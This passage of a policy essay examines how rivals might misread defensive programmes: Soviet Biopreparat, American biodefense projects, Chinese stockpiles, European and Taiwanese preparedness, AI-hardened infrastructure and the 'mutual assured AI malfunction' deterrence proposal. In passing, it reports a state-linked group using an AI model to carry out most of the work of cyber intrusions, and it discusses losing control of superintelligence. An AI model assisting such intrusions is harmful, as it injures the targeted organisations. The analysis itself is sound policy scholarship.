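The main treaty on the subject, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, allows for this by letting states keep disease agents in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. NTI (2025), a nonproliferation organization, explains that the negotiators chose a broad definition based on hostile intent because the same biology can heal or harm. Whether a laboratory's work is legal can therefore depend on what its directors intend to do with it, which satellite images cannot show. The convention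 has no inspectors, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues see no biological equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant, a large and distinctive facility that outsiders could watch.

Robert Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when offense had the advantage and was indistinguishable from defense. Biology may meet both conditions. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call biology "offense-dominant" because pathogens copy themselves, while defenses are expensive and slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that also suggests offense has the advantage and that AI may increase that advantage.

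But Jervis was describing weapons that a frightened state might rush to use. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, the physician Junaid Nabi (2026) argues that blowback and a strong taboo still deter most governments, though not necessarily terrorists, from using disease as a weapon. The offensive advantage may therefore matter more for small groups than for the rivalry between states.

### Biopreparat and a suspicion that was right

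The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed biological weapons. Biopreparat also did genuine medical work, and its institutes could pass for ordinary research centers. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that the program weaponized smallpox on an industrial scale and came to light only in the 1990s.

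A worst-case reading of Soviet biology in the 1970s would have been correct. The same leaders also funded civil defense, where the worst-case reading exaggerated both the program and their confidence in it. The government's sincerity in one field was therefore a poor guide to its conduct in the other.

Outsiders did have one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people in the surrounding city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a weapons accident. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. He later led the team that traced the deaths to the facility and published its findings in 1994.

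American officials who assumed the worst about the Soviet Union were right about Sverdlovsk but probably wrong, in the same few years, about the alleged toxin attacks known as yellow rain. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that its allies had sprayed over villages in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings, and most specialists now doubt the accusation.

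Witnesses settled the question of Biopreparat, so nobody had to infer the program from Soviet vaccines or protective clothing. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials visited several sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States and described the program in his memoir, *Biohazard*.

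Alibek also described how Soviet officials had misread the United States. They assumed that President Richard Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons in 1969, and that the Americans had merely hidden their program better. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, and what he saw convinced him that the offensive program had ended. His colleagues had made the mistake that Team B called mirror-imaging. Because they were running a weapons program behind a civilian front, they supposed that their rival was doing the same, and this belief helped them justify their own work.

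The discovery of Biopreparat shows that the Soviet Union had built biological weapons, but not that Moscow planned to start a biological war. Nabi notes that the Soviet Union never deployed the weapons operationally. An analyst who assumed the worst and correctly suspected the program could still have misjudged its purpose.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times described three secret American projects begun under President Bill Clinton. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet biological bomb to learn how it would behave. A Pentagon agency had built a small production plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. It had made only harmless material there. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified organism that Russian scientists had described, to check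 whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

The Bush administration said that all three projects were defensive and consistent with the convention. Officials had already disagreed about whether the bomb was legal. The convention's exception for protective work covers disease agents, but a separate clause bans equipment designed to deliver them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Some officials thought that copying a bomb violated this clause, while government lawyers concluded that the tests were defensive and therefore legal. Both opinions were reasonable, because the bomb was originally designed for a hostile purpose but copied without one.

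Six weeks before the article appeared, the administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and site visits to the convention. Critics also pointed out that Washington had omitted the projects from the annual declarations that convention members make to reassure one another.

A Russian analyst who reasoned as Team B had about Soviet shelters could have made a strong case that the United States had revived its offensive biological weapons program. The United States had a bomb design, a hidden plant and a plan to make a modified organism, and it had just refused visits. But no public evidence has since shown such a revival, and each project had a defensive explanation that fitted its details. The plant, for instance, was tiny and made nothing dangerous.

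The critics were right about the effect of secret defensive work, however. Other governments could not check the explanation, and any government that wanted to cheat could cite the work as an example in its own defense.

Weeks later someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting seventeen others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense institute. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the spores used to attack Americans came from a laboratory meant to protect them, even though the government had no hostile purpose.

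### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia said that the United States had been financing military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. The claim drew on some true facts. Since 2005 the Pentagon had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. Some of them held dangerous organisms, as public health laboratories do.

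The money came from a program that grew out of American efforts to dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how the United States helped to eliminate biological weapons facilities across the former Soviet Union, found civilian work for weapons scientists, and made laboratories safer and better at detecting outbreaks. This effort to clean up after Biopreparat became the basis for an accusation that the Americans were doing what Biopreparat had done.

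Russia called a UN Security Council meeting on March 11. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, described a network of 30 laboratories in Ukraine and said that researchers had studied how migrating birds and bats could carry disease. Scientists have ordinary reasons to study this, since migrating birds spread bird flu. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, answered that Ukraine had no biological weapons program and that its laboratories worked on public health. She suggested that Moscow might be preparing an excuse to use such weapons itself.

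Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine. She also said at the council's meetings that year that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Her answer was accurate, but it couldn't clear anyone, because the UN had not inspected the laboratories and could report only that it had no evidence.

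Russia then used the convention's own procedures. The member states met in Geneva in September 2022 to hear Russia's questions and the American and Ukrainian answers, but reached no agreement. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

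Chinese officials had supported the Russian questions from the start. On March 8 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries and should open them to scrutiny. He was treating American support for a laboratory as control of it. Chinese officials have also long complained, accurately, that Washington blocked the inspection agreement in 2001.

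The Ukrainian case is weak evidence that Russian leaders feared an attack. They made the accusation after invading, when they needed reasons for the war, and independent specialists found no support for it. The case is better evidence that a government can use a biodefense program to accuse the country that pays for it. The Pentagon funding, foreign sites and stored organisms were all real and easy to document, so Russia had only to add a claim of hostile intent. The United States had published basic information about the program, which did not prevent the accusation but did help other governments judge it.

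### What AI adds, and how much of it exists

People expect AI to help biodefense mainly by finding outbreaks sooner, speeding up the design of vaccines and treatments, and improving government stockpiles. Many of the tools are already widespread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. A government's use of such tools therefore reveals very little about its intentions.

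Better surveillance is mostly a plan. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes health systems that often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, and recommends an AI system to combine data from clinics, wastewater, air sampling and genetic sequencing. Wastewater monitoring and sequencing already exist, but nobody has yet joined them into the national system it proposes. Nabi doubts that the current American network, which looks for natural variants of known diseases, could recognize an organism designed to be unfamiliar.

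Design has advanced further. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of virtually all known proteins, work that earned its developers half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers can use these predictions to choose which drug candidates to test first. But according to the Belfer Center's account, every candidate must still go through laboratory work, animal studies and human trials before its value is known. Vaccine makers set the record for speed during the COVID-19 pandemic, before today's AI tools existed. The American government has not yet met its 2022 goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat.

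AI has done least for reserves. The antiviral drugs, protective equipment and other supplies in today's stockpile depend little on it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, is exploring AI for small automated plants that could make vaccines near an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a national reserve of companies that would supply computing power, design work and manufacturing in an emergency, modeled on an arrangement under which airlines lend aircraft to the military, but Congress has not created it.

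The best demonstrated example of AI-enabled defense began as a simulated attack. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, producing about 76,000 variants. They then tested whether the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order would recognize the variants. Nabi reports that several of the programs did poorly and that updated software caught 97 percent of the variants.

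The researchers published their work in *Science*, and screening improved as a result. But a foreign intelligence service that knew only that an American company was designing thousands of disguised toxins would have had good reason for alarm. To an observer who didn't know about its final step, the experiment would have looked like weapons research rather than a safety test.

AI may also reduce a rival's warning of a biological attack. If vaccines take years to develop, a government that wants to protect its people before spreading a disease must run trials and produce doses in peacetime, when others may notice. If AI shortened development to a few weeks, rivals would have less to notice. Faster design would help the victim just as much, however, because the attacked country could produce its own vaccine sooner and the attack would achieve less. Both effects are inferred, since current tools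 do not yet work at that speed, and even with very fast design the attacker would still have to manufacture and give out millions of doses in public.

### Two American proposals of 2026

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior officials, treats AI as both a threat and a remedy. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in a plan the group first published in 2021. The commission cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could consult an advanced AI model. The trials tested only written plans, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think AI advice does not yet replace hands-on laboratory skill, though they expect the gap to shrink.

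The commission wants government and industry to invest in outbreak forecasting, faster diagnosis and drug discovery. It also wants better screening of DNA orders, secure facilities for testing AI models before release, and tools to trace where a disease came from. It expects defense and intelligence agencies to benefit along with hospitals and universities, and it calls for work with international partners.

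The commission never considers how a rival government might see the program. It describes the offensive risks as things adversaries might do and the defensive work as things the United States should do, without asking whether an adversary would classify these activities the same way.

The commission's recommendation to have data, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis would probably reassure a rival anyway. The KGB, which watched for sudden changes, would probably have paid little attention to a laboratory that had been open for ten years. An analyst who thought like Team B would take less comfort from a steady program.

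Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further and present resilience as a way to deter attack. Threats of retaliation may fail when nobody can prove who spread a disease. They therefore propose reducing the damage an attack could do and speeding up recovery, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits". The critics of the 1970s thought that protecting a population made its government bolder, whereas the Harvard group thinks it makes the country a less attractive target. Both can be true, and which effect a rival fears depends on what it thinks the protected government wants.

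The group's central institution would be a National Institute for Bioresilience with three levels. At the base, universities and start-ups would get computing power, data and AI models for work on ordinary diseases. At the top, emergency teams would deploy to outbreaks. At the middle level, which would be closed, government laboratories and private partners with security clearances would do research on high-risk organisms, including "harmful biological design" and gain-of-function work, which changes organisms in ways that can make them more dangerous.

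There is a serious reason for the closed level. Someone has to find out how much an AI model could help a person who wanted to make a weapon, and testing that in the open would teach the public the answer. Under the proposal, a review board would oversee the research, and there would be strict limits on who could see the data. But from outside, the middle level would look much like the projects disclosed in 2001. Foreign governments would know that American scientists, some of them in military laboratories, were designing dangerous organisms in secret, and they would have to take it on trust that the purpose was defensive.

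The study's opening framework discusses adversaries as possible attackers whose confidence American resilience should reduce, but not as rivals that might be afraid of the United States. The chapter on resilience comes closer to that question. It recommends regular talks between American and Chinese officials, scientists and companies about the danger that either side might misinterpret an unusual outbreak or an AI-enabled breakthrough, or that a third party might exploit the confusion. This is the clearest recognition in either proposal that a scientific advance could frighten a rival.

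The same chapter treats openness partly as a means of pressure. It suggests that if the United States reports fully under the convention, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may feel obliged to do the same. Those governments might instead ask what happens on the closed level.

American writers already apply a similar suspicion to China. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that in biology "innovation infrastructure is security infrastructure", meaning that American companies and laboratories help keep the United States safe. A Chinese official could say the same about Chinese ones, and the study lists China's gene bank and its protein models among the country's strategic strengths. The Belfer Center's writers warn that the United States cannot assume its rivals will accept the same ethical limits. Senator Todd Young, who chairs a congressional commission on biotechnology, told CBN News that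 the Chinese were focusing on biotechnology that would help their soldiers. The outlet also reported his concern that Beijing was trying to turn biotechnology into a weapon.

Given Biopreparat, such concerns are not absurd. But they could be wrong, as Soviet officials were about Nixon, and evidence that a country is good at biology cannot show whether the concerns are justified.

### Who expects a misreading

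The closest thing to a prediction comes from DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), who write from the US National Defense University but give their own views. In *Artificial Intelligence*, they warn that someone could use fabricated or distorted disease surveillance data to falsely accuse a competitor of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. They think such an accusation could cause a political crisis and even serve to justify military escalation. They also expect some governments to reject AI systems for checking compliance, out of fear of spying or distrust of an algorithm they cannot examine.

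This prediction concerns lies more than honest mistakes, and Russia's claims about Ukraine fit it even though they did not depend on AI. But a lie can lead to an honest mistake. An official who believes false data may be as frightened as one who has discovered a real threat, much as KGB headquarters was alarmed by reports that its own officers doubted.

ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that treating biotechnology as a strategic asset creates a security dilemma, because governments respond by competing and cutting back scientific cooperation. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) lists an arms race in AI-driven biotechnology among its ethical concerns. Neither source examines how a specific rival would view a specific defensive program.

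None of these writers compares AI-enabled biodefense with Soviet civil defense. That comparison is an inference from the historical case, as is the expectation that a rival would reason about an American vaccine program as Team B did about Soviet shelters. Russian and Chinese officials have complained publicly about American laboratories abroad and the lack of inspections. Their complaints show a willingness to accuse American biodefense of hiding weapons, but not what AI would add to their suspicions.

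### Features that would alarm a rival

The three historical cases help identify which parts of a program would worry another government, and each also shows the risk of judging a program by one part alone.

| Feature | Why it would alarm a rival | What complicates the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nobody outside can check the stated purpose | The 2001 projects were secret but appear to have been defensive, and Russia accused laboratories whose American funding was public |
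| Military control | The same organization would carry out an attack | Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind civilian management |
| Protection for one population only | It removes blowback for that population and leaves others exposed | Most governments protect their own citizens first |
| Research that creates new dangers | Scientists must make something that an attacker would want | The Microsoft researchers did this to improve screening and published the results |

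Dangerous research is most alarming when it is secret, since publication allowed outsiders to see the purpose of the Microsoft experiment. Military funding is more common and gives a rival less reason for suspicion, because armies have always lost soldiers to disease and have ordinary reasons to pay for vaccines. Such funding is more worrying if the military also chooses which diseases to study and conceals the choice.

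The suspicion that a biodefense will protect only one population is closest to the original fear about shelters. In its more extreme form, a government is suspected of designing a disease that harms only certain ethnic groups. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that foreigners were collecting biological samples from different ethnic groups across Russia, after reports that the US Air Force had sought samples from Russian donors. The Air Force explained that it was studying muscle and bone injuries and needed the new samples to match an earlier set. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider such a weapon extremely difficult to make, partly because hostile neighbors are often genetically similar. But the Belfer Center's writers call it feasible though technically difficult, and note that large genetic databases built for medicine could help to identify target groups. AI needs such databases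 to design personalized treatments, so a government that collects them for doctors should expect to be asked whether it is designing a weapon.

Other parts of biodefense would give a rival little reason to worry. Wastewater monitoring detects an outbreak whoever caused it, and does not help anyone start one. Treatments for common infections have obvious civilian uses. A manufacturing method that can produce vaccines against many diseases does not suggest that a country is preparing for a particular one, although it would also help an attacker prepare faster.

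Which countries a government chooses to protect also matters. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want regional centers abroad that could make and store vaccines, and agreements to share genetic data quickly. But the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, and they now propose separate agreements with "priority partners". A warning network open to nearly every country would then be limited to chosen partners, and a government outside it could reasonably see it as belonging to an alliance.

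Nabi would separate defense against deliberate attack from preparation for natural epidemics, because he thinks the joint American strategy neglects the tools needed to catch an attacker. That might make the public health work easier for foreigners to trust. But the rest could no longer be explained as public health work, and a rival would see a smaller, more secretive program concerned only with biological weapons. If the two stay together, a rival could suspect that real medical work is hiding a weapons program, as it did at Biopreparat.

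Offering vaccines to a rival would be stronger evidence of good faith than any of these arrangements, because a government that meant to spread a disease would not want its target to be immune. The offer would have to come early, because a rival could learn very little from seeing a government treat its own people first in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries vaccinated much of their own population before sending many doses abroad, even though they were not preparing an attack.

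## Stockpiles, household preparedness and AI-hardened infrastructure

China has 18 percent of the world's people and, by American estimates for 2022, 69 percent of its corn reserves, 60 percent of its rice reserves and 51 percent of its wheat reserves. Beijing keeps the size of these reserves secret. American analysts therefore have to estimate how much grain and oil China has stored and then infer what it is for, as their predecessors did with Soviet shelters.

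The fullest official attempt to assess China's resilience measures is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, held a hearing on Chinese stockpiling in June 2024.

### Grain, oil and what a reserve is for

Some analysts see the reserves as preparation for war. *Is China getting ready to invade Taiwan?* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that Gregory Wischer, who works for a minerals company, told the commissioners that stockpiling minerals was one potential sign of a plan to invade Taiwan. *Is China stockpiling resources in case of future war?* (Bangkok Post) quotes Mike Studeman, a former commander of the Office of Naval Intelligence, as saying that Xi Jinping "is preparing his country for a showdown".

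China also has reasons for stockpiling that have nothing to do with Taiwan. It must feed about a fifth of the world's people on 8 percent of its arable land, and some 30 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. During the trade war of 2018, Beijing put a 25 percent tariff on American soybeans, and the American share of China's soybean imports fell from 41 to 19 percent. The Economist's *China stockpiles oil, metals and food* explains a later burst of buying as protection against another trade war with President Donald Trump.

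The timing of China's grain purchases gives little support to the alarmed interpretation. American agricultural officials estimate that Chinese corn stocks peaked in 2016 and wheat and rice stocks in 2019, and that rice stocks have since fallen by about a tenth. Soviet shelter building also leveled off while American concern about it was growing. A steady reserve could still mean that China already has as much grain as it wants for a war, but it does not suggest that the government is hurrying to prepare.

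China's oil storage capacity roughly tripled between 2005 and 2024, while its consumption doubled. Imports rose from 57 percent of its crude supply in 2013 to 76 percent in 2023, and most of the imported oil passes through the Strait of Malacca, which a hostile navy could close. Gabriel Collins, a former Defense Department analyst, argues in *Energy Stockpiling as a China Strategic Warning Indicator* (2024) that trends in energy storage can be an important signal that a country is preparing for war.

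Estimates of how long China's stored oil would last depend mostly on assumptions about rationing, much as estimates of Soviet deaths depended on assumptions about evacuation. In May 2024 China had about 942 million barrels of crude in tanks above ground, enough to replace imports for 83 days at the 2023 rate of 11.3 million barrels a day. But Collins assumed that in a blockade Beijing would stop exporting fuel, ration civilians and keep its pipelines running, and that each 100 million barrels would then last about two months, or about 19 months for all the crude in the tanks. This implies drawing only 1.7 million barrels a day from storage, 15 percent of normal imports, so Chinese drivers and factories would have to use much less oil.

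Timothy Heath, a researcher at RAND, testified at the same hearing that the stockpiles were unremarkable (Heath 2024, *Is China Prepared for War?*). He compared China's 300 to 400 million barrels with the 364 million in the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve. His figure for China is less than half of the 942 million because it leaves out oil held outside the state reserve. The comparison also weakens the case for alarm, since China imports most of its oil and so has more reason than the United States to keep a large reserve.

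Collins found the stockpiles "very concerning" alongside China's military buildup. The Economist's *Why is Xi Jinping building secret commodity stockpiles in China* reports his remark but judges the hoarding more likely to be defensive, because the reserves were not yet large enough to make China secure in a war. That judgment could stop holding as the reserves grow. The same article cites a forecast that China would add up to 700 million barrels by the end of 2025, which would last another 14 months at Collins's rate.

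The commissioners thought the reserves mattered even if China's motives were entirely domestic. A country with a year of fuel and food has less to fear from a blockade or trade sanctions, which are the main ways Washington could punish it without shooting. The commissioners concluded that American policy might therefore have to rely more on credible military preparations. The reserves could thus lead the United States to emphasize force, which would give Beijing another reason to stockpile.

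### Air-raid shelters and mobilization offices

China built many of its air-raid shelters in the 1960s and 1970s and then let them decay. Xi called for improvements in 2016, and the cities facing Taiwan have been among the most active. Officials in Xiamen introduced a digital guide to evacuation routes in 2022 and inspected more than 30 old shelters in March 2024. In 2023 a district of Quanzhou listed 18 building projects that might include shelters, among them schools and housing.

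Chinese law requires new urban buildings to include underground space that can serve as a shelter, so a city that builds housing also builds shelters. An analyst looking for a war plan could therefore read too much into that map. The officials in Xiamen were also checking whether the old tunnels had commercial uses. Devin Thorne, a threat analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told the commissioners that the work was probably a long-term effort rather than an urgent one, and that it fitted a leadership that thought war was becoming more likely.

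The mobilization offices are harder to explain as ordinary administration. Since 2022 local governments have opened National Defense Mobilization Offices, which took over paperwork from the army's provincial commands. They are housed in the agencies that plan the local economy, so that planners have to consider what the army might need. The army had also drawn up an index of more than 4,000 kinds of military and civilian resources it could use in wartime.

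China's mobilization system had worked poorly. In 2018 a Chinese military source described an official who could not name the units of his own mobilization organization, and noted that the case was not unusual. A government might fix such a system simply because it works badly, and a working system also helps with floods and epidemics. However, Richter and Wang (2025), in *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System*, describe a deliberate move away from emergency response and economic subsidies toward preparing for war. China's legislature revised the mobilization law on August 28, 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War expects the revision to widen the state's powers (*China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*).

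Heath distinguishes military preparedness from national war preparation. Every army buys weapons, trains and plans, whether or not its government expects to fight. National war preparation means changing civilian policy to make combat easier, and he thinks governments rarely accept that disruption unless they anticipate a war. He found ample evidence of military preparedness in China but little of national war preparation. China reported spending under 2 percent of its national income on defense, while Russia was spending 6 to 9 percent during its war in Ukraine. Chinese hospitals were prepared for earthquakes at most, not for war.

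The distinction is useful but does not settle what a stockpile means. Heath lists stockpiling among the measures Russia took before its wars in Ukraine, yet he attributes Chinese stockpiling to an unstable world economy. He treats the two cases differently because Moscow had spent years trying to persuade the public and the bureaucracy that war was coming, and he saw no such campaign in China. A reader who distrusts his judgment of Chinese politics would therefore find China's oil stockpile just as worrying as before.

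The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's position fell between Heath's and that of the alarmed witnesses. It found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war, but thought China was readier for one than five years earlier and that outsiders would have less warning. In the most alarming interpretation, the commissioners wrote, the measures could be gradual and "purposely less detectable" steps toward a war footing. T. K. Jones had made a similar argument about Soviet sandbags that no satellite could see. Unlike Team B, the commissioners also set out the innocent explanations at length and warned against premature conclusions about intentions.

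Xi's May 2023 instruction to security officials to practice "extreme scenario thinking" caused unease, partly because the scenarios could include the consequences of an attack that China itself started. The instruction could equally reflect the prudence McNamara recommended when he told American planners to assume the worst plausible case.

### Household supplies in Europe and Taiwan

On March 26, 2025, the European Commission's *EU Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) announced a plan with 30 main actions to prepare for disasters and attacks. The plan asks governments to stockpile critical equipment and the public to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. According to Reuters' *EU tells the public to hold 72 hours of emergency supplies*, it is meant to address risks ranging from natural disasters and cyberattacks to armed aggression against member states. The Commission's president, Ursula von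 der Leyen, spoke of floods and wildfires. Birchard (2025), in *EU crisis preparedness*, sums up the official message as "Prepare, but don't panic."

The Nordic countries had already addressed war more directly. In November 2024 Sweden began sending every household an updated booklet, *In Case of Crisis or War*, a successor to one first issued in 1943. It explains how to store water, find a shelter and stop bleeding, and tells readers to treat any report that Sweden has stopped resisting as false. Norway mailed its own booklet to more than two million households, and Finland put its advice online.

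Russian officials' loud complaints about Europe that month concerned weapons. On March 7, after EU leaders agreed to raise defense spending, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned of "appropriate retaliatory measures," according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Condemns EU's 'Confrontational Rhetoric' After Pledge to Boost Defense Spending* (2025). Six days later the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the buildup was designed to provoke a war, according to TASS's *EU's militarization strategy aims at inciting war*. Both spoke before the preparedness strategy appeared. TASS's *Russia to take EU militarization into account* reports that Zakharova said at another briefing that Moscow would consider the EU's "rapid militarization" when upgrading its own weapons.

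These statements are weak evidence that anyone in Moscow sees household stockpiles as a threat. Three days of supplies would not help a country fight a long war or make a European leader much bolder in a crisis. They would help people stay calm through a blackout, making it harder for a hostile government to cause panic. Even so, a speaker who already accuses Europe of "positioning Russia as the main enemy", as Peskov did, could easily cite the strategy as further evidence, because it covers armed aggression against EU members and Russia is the obvious potential aggressor.

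The Strategist's *Holding out* (2026) points out that Taiwan, as an island, could not bring in supplies overland during a blockade, as Ukraine can from some of its seven neighbors. It urges Taiwan to build up stocks and prepare its people psychologically for hardship. In 2025 Taiwan's government issued a new civil defense handbook that covers earthquakes and typhoons as well as invasion. Like the Swedish booklet, it says that any claim that the government has surrendered is false. Blockades and bombardments are meant to make a population give in quickly, which is less likely if the public expects to hold out.

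Chinese officials usually respond to Taiwan's preparations by accusing its governing party of dragging the island toward war. When Taiwan began its annual Han Kuang exercise in July 2025, which ran alongside civilian air-raid drills, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman dismissed it as a bluff meant to tie the public to the independence cause. He was talking more about soldiers than households, but he belittled the preparations much as Radio Moscow had belittled foreign shelters in 1978.

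China and Taiwan are both storing fuel and food so that a blockade would hurt less. American analysts encourage the Taiwanese effort and worry about the Chinese one, because they expect China to be the attacker. That expectation may well be right, but it determines how they interpret the stockpiles, so the stockpiles add little evidence about who will attack.

### What AI-enabled hardening would take from a rival

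Hackers can also threaten a country's power, water and transport without a blockade. According to the think tank Beyond the Horizon's summary of a 2025 American report, intruders in a Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon entered such systems in the United States, meaning to cause panic and paralyze American mobilization if a conflict broke out.

If American engineers used AI to find and close those entry points, Washington would see itself as removing intruders. Beijing would lose a way to slow an American intervention over Taiwan, and might conclude that Washington had become freer to intervene. Americans who worried about Soviet shelters reasoned the same way, but Beijing's reaction here is an inference, not something Chinese officials have said.

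In automated repair, a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to a piece of software until something breaks, or an AI model checks the code for mistakes. The model then works out the cause, writes a correction, and runs tests to confirm that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. Finally, the people who maintain the software accept the correction and users install it.

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. The finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest shows that machines can do most of the work of finding and fixing known types of flaw in code they can read. It is weaker evidence that they could protect a water utility's old control equipment,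 whose code may be secret and which operators cannot easily switch off to update.

Attackers can use the same skill to find flaws and exploit them instead of fixing them. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said that a few of the intrusions succeeded. These results are better read as a minimum, since they come from 2025 systems and newer models are more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treated it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

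Whether attackers or defenders gain may depend on how quickly users install patches. Once a company publishes a patch, an attacker can study it to find the original flaw and then attack everyone who has not yet updated. AI makes that study faster. An electricity company that updates twice a year could therefore become less safe as software companies fix their products faster.

Recovery can matter as much as prevention. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the operators restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. AI could help a larger grid detect an intrusion, isolate the damaged part and choose the order in which to restart power stations. But it cannot produce a spare transformer, and a utility may wait years for one.

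| Measure | What a rival loses | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated repair of software flaws | Secret access gained in peacetime and saved for a crisis | Owners must install the corrections |
| AI-defended power grid | Blackouts as a means of pressure, or of delaying an army's departure | Missiles and saboteurs can still destroy substations |
| Faster recovery | The hope that a single attack would have lasting effects | Spare equipment and repair crews |

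None of these measures protects a city from a nuclear weapon, so they leave nuclear deterrence intact. They do weaken non-nuclear threats that a government might make.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most direct parallel with assured destruction comes from a proposal about AI projects themselves. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, might dominate every other state. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.

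If one state tried to race ahead in AI, its rivals would act before it succeeded. They could spy on the project, sabotage it secretly, openly attack its power supply or computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that since each side knows this, neither can expect to win by racing ahead. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and thought it already described the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommended that governments make clear how they would escalate, allow some inspection, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

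In such a system, exposed data centers support deterrence as exposed cities did for McNamara. If a government buries its largest AI cluster, gives it its own power plant and disconnects it from outside networks, it may only want to keep out thieves and terrorists. But it has also weakened its rivals' threat to stop the project, and they could reasonably ask what the project is for.

A simple calculation shows how little hardening might be enough to make the race worthwhile. Let V be the value of success, C the owner's loss if rivals wreck the project, and p the chance that they do. The race is worthwhile when (1 − p) × V is greater than p × C, or equivalently when p is less than V ÷ (V + C). The following numbers are only illustrative. In a nuclear war the losses far exceed any gain, so C might be nine times V, and a 10 percent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter. If the only loss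 is some buildings and chips, C might be a ninth of V, and rivals would need a 90 percent chance of success to deter the owner. Hardening that lowered their chance from 95 to 80 percent would then make the race worthwhile.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar objection in a RAND commentary the same month. They thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence failed because under mutual assured destruction a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens a preventive attack on a rival's project. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop work that a country could spread across many sites. The forecaster Peter Wildeford added that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas there is no agreement on which step in AI development would justify sabotage.

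Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that rivals may be misled by counting chips and data centers, because a better method can produce a strong model with less computing power. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to react, and the heavier spying needed to keep watch could look like preparation for an attack.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in August 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They said the largest projects are hard to hide from a competent intelligence service because they need enormous data centers and many employees. They also argued that nuclear deterrence had worked with vague red lines, and suggested watching above all for AI systems that improve AI with little human help. They considered MAIM better than the alternatives but did not claim it was safe.

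The reply is more convincing about spying than about protection. Employees and power lines may reveal that a project exists, but knowing where a buried data center is does not mean anyone can disable it. A threat to bomb it is also hard to believe when the owner has nuclear weapons.

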